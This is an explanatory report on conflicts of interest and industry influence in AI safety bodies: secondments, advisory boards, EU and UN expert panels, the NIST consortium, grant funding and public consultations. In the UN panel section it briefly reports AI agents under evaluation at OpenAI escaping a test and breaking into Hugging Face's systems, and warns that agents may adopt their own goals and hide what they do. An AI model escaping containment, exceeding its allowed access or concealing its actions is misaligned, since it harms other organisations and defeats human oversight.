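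DSIT's own records are the most relevant, but they are scattered across its teams. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) reproduces a March 2025 answer in which the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that individual teams arranged secondments and held the data. Clark did confirm that the department had taken nobody from Hakluyt, the consultancy named in the question. In another answer that day, also on Parallel Parliament, Clark ruled out secondees from four think tanks. The Tony Blair Institute was not one of them, although Westgarth was working in the department at the time, so a member of Parliament would have had to guess which organisation to ask about to learn of him.

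One of the four was Labour Together, which is close to the governing party. Emily Middleton, a senior DSIT official, had earlier worked at Labour Together on secondment from Public Digital, a technology consultancy that also lent her to Kyle before the election. Clark's answer was still accurate, because Middleton joined DSIT as a civil servant, not a secondee.

### Inside the UK institute

None of openDemocracy's cases was a placement in the AI Security Institute. The one documented secondee there, Asiya Khan, came from the University of Plymouth. Khan joined a DSIT team that studied AI risks and moved to the institute when the department reorganised. In DSIT's 2026 brochure, Khan describes working part-time on methods for measuring harms from AI, and leading projects on risks from autonomous robots and on other countries' laws to protect internet users. This work is quite different from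 testing frontier models, and nothing in the account suggests a tie to an AI company.

No public record appears to show an AI company lending the institute a member of staff, though given how DSIT kept its records, this doesn't prove that none has. The institute also needs secondees less than a policy team does, because it can hire specialists directly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a new procedure that the institute agreed from 2024 with the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The commission approved whole classes of technical job in advance, so the institute could fill them for a fixed period without open competition. Candidates still had technical and behavioural interviews. The commission reports that people in this field expect to start work about a week after applying.

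Direct hiring avoids the most obvious problem with secondments, that the person still has another employer. But hiring without open competition does not widen the pool of applicants.

### Fellows on donors' money

A third party, rather than the government or the fellow's employer, funds some fellowships. In 2025, Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to bring AI engineers into government for 12 months. In *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the government announced the scheme and suggested that fellows would build tools with open-source models "like Meta's Llama 3.5". According to C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*, fellows join DSIT on secondment from a British employer, and the scheme refunds up to £85,000 of their salary.

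Meta (2025) argued that open-source AI lets the government develop its own tools without depending on closed systems from overseas companies. The argument is fair, but it also suits Meta, which was then promoting its open models against closed ones from OpenAI and Google. The fellows are not Meta's employees, and the work ministers described to Computer Weekly concerns health, policing and transport. Any benefit to Meta would probably come from the tools departments adopt, not from safety test results.

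The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, runs the best-known donor-funded scheme in US AI policy, paying specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its early money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working in the defence, homeland security and state departments and for congressional committees. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that might favour the largest developers. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropic and commercial interests can overlap.

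Horizon responds that it chooses fellows for their skills, takes no positions on policy and lets the host offices direct their work. Supporters of such schemes add that a congressional office can rarely afford a machine learning specialist, so without a donor it would probably get its technical advice from lobbyists. This is a good argument for outside funding but a weaker one for relying so heavily on a single donor. Even without instructing fellows, a donor can influence which subjects an office has an expert on. Politico's report came out before the government announced the US institute, so it is evidence only about the policy offices around the testers.

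An agency can also use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 to borrow someone from a state or local government, a university or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. Ordinary companies can't lend staff under the act, so OpenAI could not use it to place an employee in the US centre, but a university laboratory that OpenAI funds could. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars a borrowed researcher from matters that would affect the university's finances, but not automatically from those that would affect the companies that fund the university. NIST does not appear to publish how many of the centre's staff, if any, are on such assignments or have a donor paying their salary.

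### National experts in Brussels

The European Commission borrows staff mainly from governments. Seconded national experts usually come from a member state's public administration, which keeps paying their salary, and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance. They can generally stay for up to four years. The Commission may make exceptions for people from universities and non-profit research organisations, but a company such as the French AI developer Mistral can't lend an engineer to the EU AI Office under its secondment rules.

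National experts must act only in the Commission's interest and may not take instructions from their home government. They must also report any personal interest that could affect their independence and stay out of the matter concerned. As written, these rules are stricter than the British ones, which let companies lend staff directly to policy teams. But industry can still have influence through national governments, which may have adopted their own companies' views. In late 2023, for example, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules in the AI Act for the most general models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. An official from a ministry that took that position could bring it to Brussels without having worked for a company.

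The AI Office can take national experts on secondment, like any other part of the Commission, but there appears to be no public list of how many it has or which ministries sent them. Such a list would matter more than a similar one for the British institute, because the AI Office can fine developers that those ministries may want to protect.

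## Who sits on advisory boards, expert panels and consortia

None of the seven people on the UK institute's first advisory board worked for an AI developer. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became the institute two months later, named three national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. The two AI researchers on the board were Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, and Paul Christiano, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. The other two members were Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

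The table sorts the members of five bodies by their main job when they joined. The Alignment Project is a research fund that the UK institute runs, and the two EU bodies advise on the AI Act.

| Body | Members | Company staff and directors | Academics | Officials | Non-profits | Lay members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's advisory board, 2023 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment Project's advisers | 7 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
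| US homeland security department's AI board, 2024 | 22 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| EU Scientific Panel, 2026 | 60 | 0 | Most | Some | Some | 0 |
| EU Advisory Forum, 2026 | 174 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 36 | 0 |

Company leaders had a majority only on the American board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airports. Its members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Three of the 13 company leaders ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor, and a board on infrastructure would need such people. But the others led technology companies, and several were advising the government on the safety of products their companies sold. The governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle were the only elected officials on the board.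 The Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

The UN and its telecommunications agency convened a similar body in 2026, the AI for Good Global Commission. The chief executive of the software company Salesforce co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, and its members include Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams, relaying Axios. Unlike a professor, a chief executive can commit a company to something on the spot. That may be a good reason to convene such a group, but it doesn't make its advice independent.

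### Doubtful cases in the count

Clifford could count as either an official or an investor. The table lists him as an official because he held public posts at the time, but he had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm.

Stokes-Lampard counts as a lay member here because the taskforce chose her for a perspective from outside security and AI research. She had seen how chatbots affected diagnoses in her own surgery. But she had led organisations of doctors, not patients, and under a stricter definition, the board would have no lay members.

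One of the Alignment Project's advisers, Sydney Levine, is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, although the AI Security Institute has "TBC" beside Levine's name, presumably for "to be confirmed". Another, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University but was also on OpenAI's board when the project began, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out. The table counts Kolter with the companies because a board member's duties to the organisation are a closer tie than a research grant. The one academic on the American board, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, was starting an AI company that year.

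The table does not separate academics with company funding from the rest. Membership lists give a person's job title but not who funds their laboratory, so some of the people counted as academics probably depend on company money.

The non-profit column also mixes very different organisations. For the two British bodies, it includes Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Both of their organisations study the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody appointed either of them to speak for people whom AI might harm, though a safety researcher may well care about the public's interests. The American board's five non-profit members included leaders of civil rights groups.

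### The British board since 2023

The taskforce said in 2023 that it would announce more board members, but no later full list appears to be public. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) thanked all the members but named only Bengio, Keast-Butler and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser. The institute's *About* page names only Bengio. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that Christiano moved to the US institute in April 2024, but it is unclear whether he kept his British seat.

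More is public about Clifford because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published his interests. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists direct stakes in nearly 40 companies as of February 2025. They include Helsing, which makes military AI, but none appears to make the frontier models that the institute tests. The department had required him to sell his shares in Faculty for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement.

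The register also shows close ties among the people around the institute. Clifford had invested in Plural, the venture capital firm where Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, is a partner. A member of Clifford's family had been on secondment to the department and was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Jade Leung co-founded. Clifford declared these ties and none of them is improper, but they make it less likely that the vice-chair would bring the chair an unfamiliar point of view.

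The conditions in the register concern Clifford's job as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, which he held at the same time. They required him to stay out of government purchasing and any matter in which he had a financial interest. The department wrote that it did not expect his role at the institute to conflict with that job.

Clifford's move to Anthropic in 2026 made it more important to know who sits on the board. If he is still a member, the institute has an adviser who works for a company whose models it tests. Leung became the institute's vice-chair three weeks after Clifford's new job became public. The department's register had listed Clifford as vice-chair, so Leung may have replaced him, but the Cabinet Office announcement does not mention Clifford. The institute could clear this up by publishing a list of the board's members.

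### The EU's independent experts

The AI Act created two advisory bodies. Members of the Scientific Panel must be independent of AI companies, but members of the Advisory Forum can represent companies as long as the Forum as a whole is balanced.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026 to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. During their two-year terms, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) told them to declare anything that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including the circumstances of close family members. They must keep the declaration up to date, and the Commission publishes it. The UK institute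 has published nothing comparable for its board as a whole.

These rules exclude current company staff but not former ones. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. The rules also seem to allow a researcher whose university takes company money, or whose non-profit relies on a donor with shares in an AI company. Public declarations might reveal such ties, but someone would still have to decide whether they mattered.

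The panel must include at least one national of every EU country and no more than three from any one country. At least 80% of the experts must come from the EU or closely associated countries, such as Norway and Switzerland, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Of the 60 experts, 50 are nationals of these countries.

Nationality is a poor guide to whether experts think independently of one another. The University of Cambridge reports that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence joined the panel. The European Commission lists them as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so they look diverse even though all five have belonged to the same centre. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel.

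Ten of the experts also belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. ELLIS is large and its members disagree on many issues, so shared membership is much weaker evidence of a closed group than a shared workplace. Still, if colleagues' errors are correlated, 60 experts will provide fewer than 60 independent opinions.

The panel has more power than most advisory bodies. A simple majority of its experts can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The Commission can then use its legal powers to investigate the developer, but the panel doesn't decide the outcome. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, such as reporting serious incidents. A third of the experts can propose requesting documents from a developer, although the AI Office may refuse.

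In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, ways of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. The agenda could reflect the panel's membership, since AI safety researchers have long worried about these subjects. It could equally reflect events that summer, when AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and got into another company's systems.

### Balance in the Advisory Forum

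The European Commission says it chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. By law, the Forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small and large companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). Members must have recognised expertise in AI, which rules out laypeople.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, or about a fifth. ECNL, a non-profit that defends civil society organisations and has a seat on the Forum, considers this out of balance. The figure alone does not show that the Commission broke the rule, because universities are usually non-commercial too and could bring the non-commercial share much closer to half. But some trade associations also register as non-profits, so fewer than 36 members may be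 defending the public against the companies.

Five permanent members sit alongside the 174 (FRA, 2026). They are the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA itself), the EU's cybersecurity agency, and three bodies that write technical standards.

A seat on the Forum gives a non-profit fairly little power. The Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states, asks for them. The Commission does have to consult it before requesting technical standards, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Even so, all 36 non-profits voting together would lose to the other members by a wide margin. In July 2026 the Forum had not yet adopted voting rules or chosen its two co-chairs.

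The Forum also started late. ECNL reports that the Commission took nine months to choose the members after applications closed. The Commission therefore had no Forum to consult in the first half of 2026, when it was working on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI and the EU was negotiating amendments to the Act. The Forum must publish an annual report, which should eventually let readers compare its advice with what the Commission did.

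### The NIST consortium

In the United States, NIST launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities, civil society groups and local governments. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, said it had brought together more than 280 organisations and invited others to join. The consortium's aims now include promoting the use of American AI.

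An organisation applies to join the consortium by sending NIST a letter of interest. NIST screens the letter and then asks the organisation to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that individuals can't join on their own behalf and that the agreement must name everyone who takes part, even informally. NIST selects from complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis.

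That method treats applicants equally but does nothing to balance their interests. A large developer can easily spare an engineer for the consortium, while a tenants' group worried about automated rent-setting would struggle to find anyone with the time or the "relevant technical capabilities" that NIST asks for. The list of members therefore partly reflects who had the time and expertise to take part.

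Members work in six task groups. One writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards, which then go to the private organisations that develop the standards. These drafts could be influential, since amending a text is usually easier than replacing it. Another group deals with chemical and biological security, and a third is developing ways to measure AI's risks and impacts. NIST mentions no votes among the members, so a civil society group's name on the list is evidence only that it had a chance to contribute.

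Members also can't speak freely about the consortium. The agreement allows them a fixed paragraph describing it, and NIST says that "any further public statements should not be made". They may share NIST's own announcements, but must send opinion articles to the agency for clearance before publication. The rule is probably meant to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, and the fixed paragraph includes a statement that NIST endorses no products. But it would also stop a charity from telling the public that a task group had ignored its objections, unless NIST approved the text.

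FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether companies dominate the task groups or whether the civil society members have changed anything. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume in earnest in August 2026.

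### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK institute's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The institute's website lists 16 backers, including the institute itself. The others include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, ARIA, several philanthropic funders and four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services).

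OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The money supports outside research, not the institute's tests of OpenAI's models. But the contribution is voluntary, so OpenAI could decline to give again if it disliked the results of those tests. Many regulators instead charge companies a compulsory levy, which a company can't withdraw after a bad inspection.

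Seven expert advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, according to the institute. Most are computer scientists, and two study human thinking and behaviour. One adviser, Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board and was already advising the project when OpenAI became a funder. The adviser's post and the donation give people connected with OpenAI two ways to affect which research the project supports, though this doesn't show that the post led to the donation or the reverse.

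The project received more than 800 applications for its first grants. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants. These include grants to economists at Yale and MIT for work on the incentives surrounding AI systems, so the funding was not limited to the usual AI laboratories.

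### Yoshua Bengio's six roles

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's advisers and has held influential positions in at least five other bodies.

| Body | Bengio's position | What it allows him to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Advisory board member since 2023 | Advise |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair, with a last documented term ending in March 2026 | Set the scope and choose the writers |
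| Alignment Project | Adviser since July 2025 | Help to guide the research focus |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Chair of its advisory group | Advise |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Co-chair since March 2026 | Help to lead its assessments |
| EU Scientific Panel | One of 60 experts since June 2026 | Vote on alerts |

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) asks who checks how Yoshua Bengio's roles affect one another. Kahl does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing and thinks each appointment makes sense on its own.

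The British government has paid for two pieces of work connected with Bengio. In April 2025 it announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. Mila was to employ researchers and writers for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that the government had commissioned. The government's main reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with him as the report's chair. The arrangement is reasonable if the staff have to answer to the chair, but it means that the choice of chair largely determined who got the contract.

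Officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as the law requires. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that it existed. Kahl fairly points out that keeping an assessment confidential doesn't mean it wasn't done, but the public can't tell whether officials considered Bengio's other roles.

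LawZero's grant is worth up to £697,756 over 21 months. It pays for staff and overheads and goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. The Alignment Project's first 60 grants would have averaged £450,000 even if it had spent its entire £27 million on them, so the maximum value of LawZero's grant is above the average. The project offers up to £1 million and sometimes more, so the grant's size isn't suspicious in itself.

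In October 2026 the government told the Lords that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". This safeguard answers the most obvious objection, that Bengio might have helped to choose his own project. The question also covered what interests the advisers had declared and when they had to stand aside, but according to Kahl the government addressed neither point.

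An adviser could help a future applicant without seeing any applications, by persuading a fund to favour one kind of research. The Alignment Project published its first call for proposals on the day it announced its advisers, so they could have influenced that call only if the institute had consulted them beforehand. The government has not said whether the institute did. The advisers could influence later calls because they are now in place.

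Bengio's main ties are to a university, a public research institute and a non-profit, and he has warned about the dangers of AI companies' products, so his case is not really one of industry influence. The greater risk is that a minister might read a British-backed report, a UN assessment and an EU alert that all warn of losing control of AI, and not notice that Bengio had a part in all three.

Other people do limit his influence. He is one of 40 members of the UN panel, and a panel of representatives from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advises him on the safety report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Those representatives can argue with him, but as the report's chair he chose its writers.

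Kahl also suggests that one appointment can lead to another. When Britain chose Bengio to chair the report, it cited his membership of a UN advisory board as a credential. The appointments alone don't show whether several governments independently concluded that he was the best person available, which is plausible for the world's most cited computer scientist, or whether some of them relied on the others' judgement.

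The UK institute could publish the interests its advisers declare and the decisions they stay out of. It could also limit how many of its own boards, reports and funds one person helps to direct. No government could police every position Bengio holds abroad, and this limit would leave Canada and the UN free to make their own choices.

### The UN panel and its donors

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more thorough selection process than the British board appears to have. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the UN chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants. Kahl reports that the UN assessed the members' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary.

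The UN's *Panel Members* lists people from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and from all five UN regions. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Her role makes the panel's leadership broader than that of most AI bodies, though a Nobel laureate is not a typical member of the public. Four members belong to ELLIS (ELLIS, 2026).

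How the panel handles conflicts of interest once its members are at work is less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the founding resolution did not say how the panel would make its rules. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, all member states meet to decide the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. That gives governments more control, which can both threaten and protect scientific independence.

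The funders of the UN Scientific Panel on AI are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel's first report for naming them without disclosing how much they gave or how the panel manages their influence and its members' interests.

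In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement is a limited admission, since a process that arranges recusals assumes that some members will have conflicts. But the public would need to know who recused themselves from which discussions to judge whether the safeguards worked.

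An early investor in Anthropic may also pay non-profits to campaign for stricter rules, so a researcher who depends on such a donor could feel pressure to support or oppose those rules, or feel no pressure.

Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel had published a brief highly critical of OpenAI. It examined how AI agents under evaluation at the company had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Members eager to protect OpenAI's investors would probably have written a milder brief. The criticism of training methods also applies to Anthropic and other developers.

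The brief is weaker evidence that the panel is free of other interests. LawZero is developing a system with as little independent agency as possible, as an alternative to the agents that companies are building. If governments accept that the usual way of training agents is dangerous, they will find LawZero's approach more attractive. Bengio may well have founded LawZero because he already believed that the usual way is dangerous, and he may be right. But rules that cover only company jobs and shares would miss an expert's stake in his own research programme.

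## Who answers consultations and whose answers are used

People without a seat on a board can still write in when a government asks for comments. For a reply to have any effect, they must be invited and find time to write it, and an official must then read it with some care and change the text because of it. Governments often announce how many replies they received, but that number measures only the second step. Thousands of people can answer a consultation after officials and a few companies have already settled the main points.

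### An invitation-only conference

In November 2024 the UK institute held a two-day conference in San Francisco on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises that leading developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May. In its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about how guests were chosen, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the main audience was staff of the companies that had signed the commitments, especially staff who were putting them into practice, followed by researchers in related fields such as risk modelling. Anyone else could write to an address at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Jade Leung co-founded, and the organisers would judge them by the same criteria. A consumer group could therefore ask to attend but had little chance of qualifying.

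That guest list makes sense for engineers who want to compare methods. It is harder to justify for the part of the commitments that lets each company decide what level of risk is intolerable, because people outside the companies would bear much of that risk. The department declined to name the guests because their names were personal data. It also didn't list their organisations, which the request had asked for. It offered to consider paying travel costs for researchers who could not otherwise attend, while company staff had to pay their own.

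A technical body needs to hold meetings like this conference, which nobody presented as a public consultation. But early conversations often determine which options a later consultation offers, and the people who respond to it may not know those conversations took place.

### Who comments on American AI policy

American federal agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information in online files called dockets, and anyone can comment on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 dockets about AI from 10 agencies. The researchers selected them from 208 keyword search results, keeping those that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They obtained 13,698 comments and used freedom of information requests to seek 146 that the agencies had not published.

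They then removed every comment shorter than two pages, because earlier research had found that such comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed unreadable files and copies of letters from mass campaigns. The table gives the results. The figure for other exclusions is the remainder after subtracting the published numbers.

| Comments | Number | Share of all comments obtained |
|---|---|---|
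| Obtained | 13,698 | 100% |
| Excluded as too short | 10,452 | 76% |
| Too short and from individuals | 8,327 | 61% |
| Excluded for other reasons | 582 | 4% |
| Analysed | 2,664 | 19% |
| Analysed and from businesses | 709 | 5% |

Individuals wrote at least 61% of the comments the researchers obtained. After exclusions, businesses were the largest of the six groups in the final set, with 27% of the comments, so individuals must have written less than 27%. The exclusions therefore removed at least 92% of individuals' comments. Businesses wrote between 5% and 25% of the original comments, depending on how many of the excluded comments whose author type is unknown came from businesses.

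Tran and colleagues reasonably excluded short comments, since they were studying the evidence that commenters cite and one-paragraph comments seldom cite any. Their exclusion doesn't show that agencies ignored the same people. Agencies must consider comments on a proposed rule, though they need not consider responses to a request for information. But officials probably filter comments too, less formally. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Other research they cite found that mass campaigns had little measurable influence on final rules.

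Two comments that the researchers reproduce and treat as duplicates show what can get lost. One came from an artist in the animation industry and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both used almost the same template to complain that AI companies had taken their work without consent or payment, and to object to a request by OpenAI and Google for special treatment under copyright law. Neither comment contained any data. The second adds nothing to an official's understanding of how copyright law works, but it matters to an official deciding whether the companies *should* get an exception, because it shows that another person who would be harmed objects. Even a thousand such letters would not show how many Americans agree, because the people who write in are not a representative sample.

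The total number of replies can therefore mislead in either direction. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, and the Canadian government received more than 11,000 responses to its consultation on a new AI strategy that October. Neither total shows how many came from companies. Individuals very probably wrote most of them, but a company's ten-page submission can easily get more of an official's attention than a hundred short complaints. Canadian officials used AI models to help sort the responses. This makes it practical to consider every reply, but a model that groups replies by theme may hide an unusual objection that a careful reader would notice.

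### What the commenters cite

Tran and colleagues tested part of Wagner's theory of information capture by counting citations. They used a language model to extract the citations from all 2,664 comments and checked the results against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. The counts are approximate, because the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and only about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

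A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. The researchers compared other groups with businesses at the same length of comment:

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

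The gap was widest for research articles. Universities cited them about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited them more than three times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm American agencies with evidence through public comments. They are weaker evidence against information capture in general. A developer that explains how its unreleased model behaved in a test gives an agency information that nobody else has, without needing to cite anything. Companies may also leave citations to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of individual businesses. They can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and congressional hearings.

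Among commenters the researchers could check, more than half had cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight of them, or 5%, accounted for 55% of these citations. They included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole. An agency that keeps receiving reports from the same few groups could end up with narrow advice even if companies wrote none of them.

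The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a decision. It did not examine what each citation was for, and many of the dockets have not produced a regulation to compare with the comments. Research on other subjects is divided. Tran and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they referred to a comment. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love attributes to the agencies' need for a record that will stand up in court. A company's name in the final document is therefore evidence that somebody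 read its comment, but not that the comment influenced the decision.

### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best-documented case of outsiders helping to write rules that an AI safety body applies. It describes how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary but makes it simpler to prove compliance to the EU AI Office. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the legislative process and left the provisions on it relatively vague. The Code's drafters therefore had to settle much of what the law would mean in practice.

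The European Commission invited developers, other companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to apply by 25 August 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, by which time the Commission had received almost 430 submissions to a separate consultation. It named the kinds of participants but did not say how many there were of each. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organisations were approved.

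Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs, another influential post besides the six in the table of his roles.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October, about two weeks before the Commission expected to share the first draft of the Code. The Commission said it held the workshop because the Code would apply mainly to these companies. That is a fair reason to ask them whether a requirement is workable, but the timing also let them discuss the contents with the chairs before the other participants had a text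 to comment on.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, about 30 companies were on the reported list of workshop invitations, less than a tenth of the approved organisations. Fifteen were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The roughly 350 other organisations took part in large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool and vote for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions, although unnamed participants said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. Some had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it.

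Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. This was true of the large meetings, but it gave little advantage to participants who couldn't speak in them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 said officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

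The Commission had promised all participants high-level minutes of the companies' workshops so that everyone could at least follow the discussion. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received the minutes.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to involve civil society. But taking part required time that small organisations didn't have. The Commission holds about 354 general feedback forms on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third, a fall of 55%. Some of this fall may be due to a separate form that the Commission added for one working group from the second draft, though replies to that form also fell, from 150 to about 107. Companies with large policy teams could presumably keep responding more easily than a charity where one person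 followed the whole process.

### Who handled the replies

The Commission hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting. People who dealt with these organisations told Corporate Europe Observatory that they collected questions, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written feedback. Whoever summarises several hundred replies can influence which points the drafters notice, even without trying to.

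All three had ties to developers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. CEPS counts Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple among its corporate members, which pay €15,000–30,000 a year. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the two campaign groups complained about the two consultancies to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the contract because the firms had a commercial interest in the rules.

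The contractors' ties don't show that anyone distorted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflicts of interest for the European Parliament, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict. He asked whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Publishing the original replies beside the summaries would be a more direct safeguard, because participants could see whether the contractors had represented them accurately.

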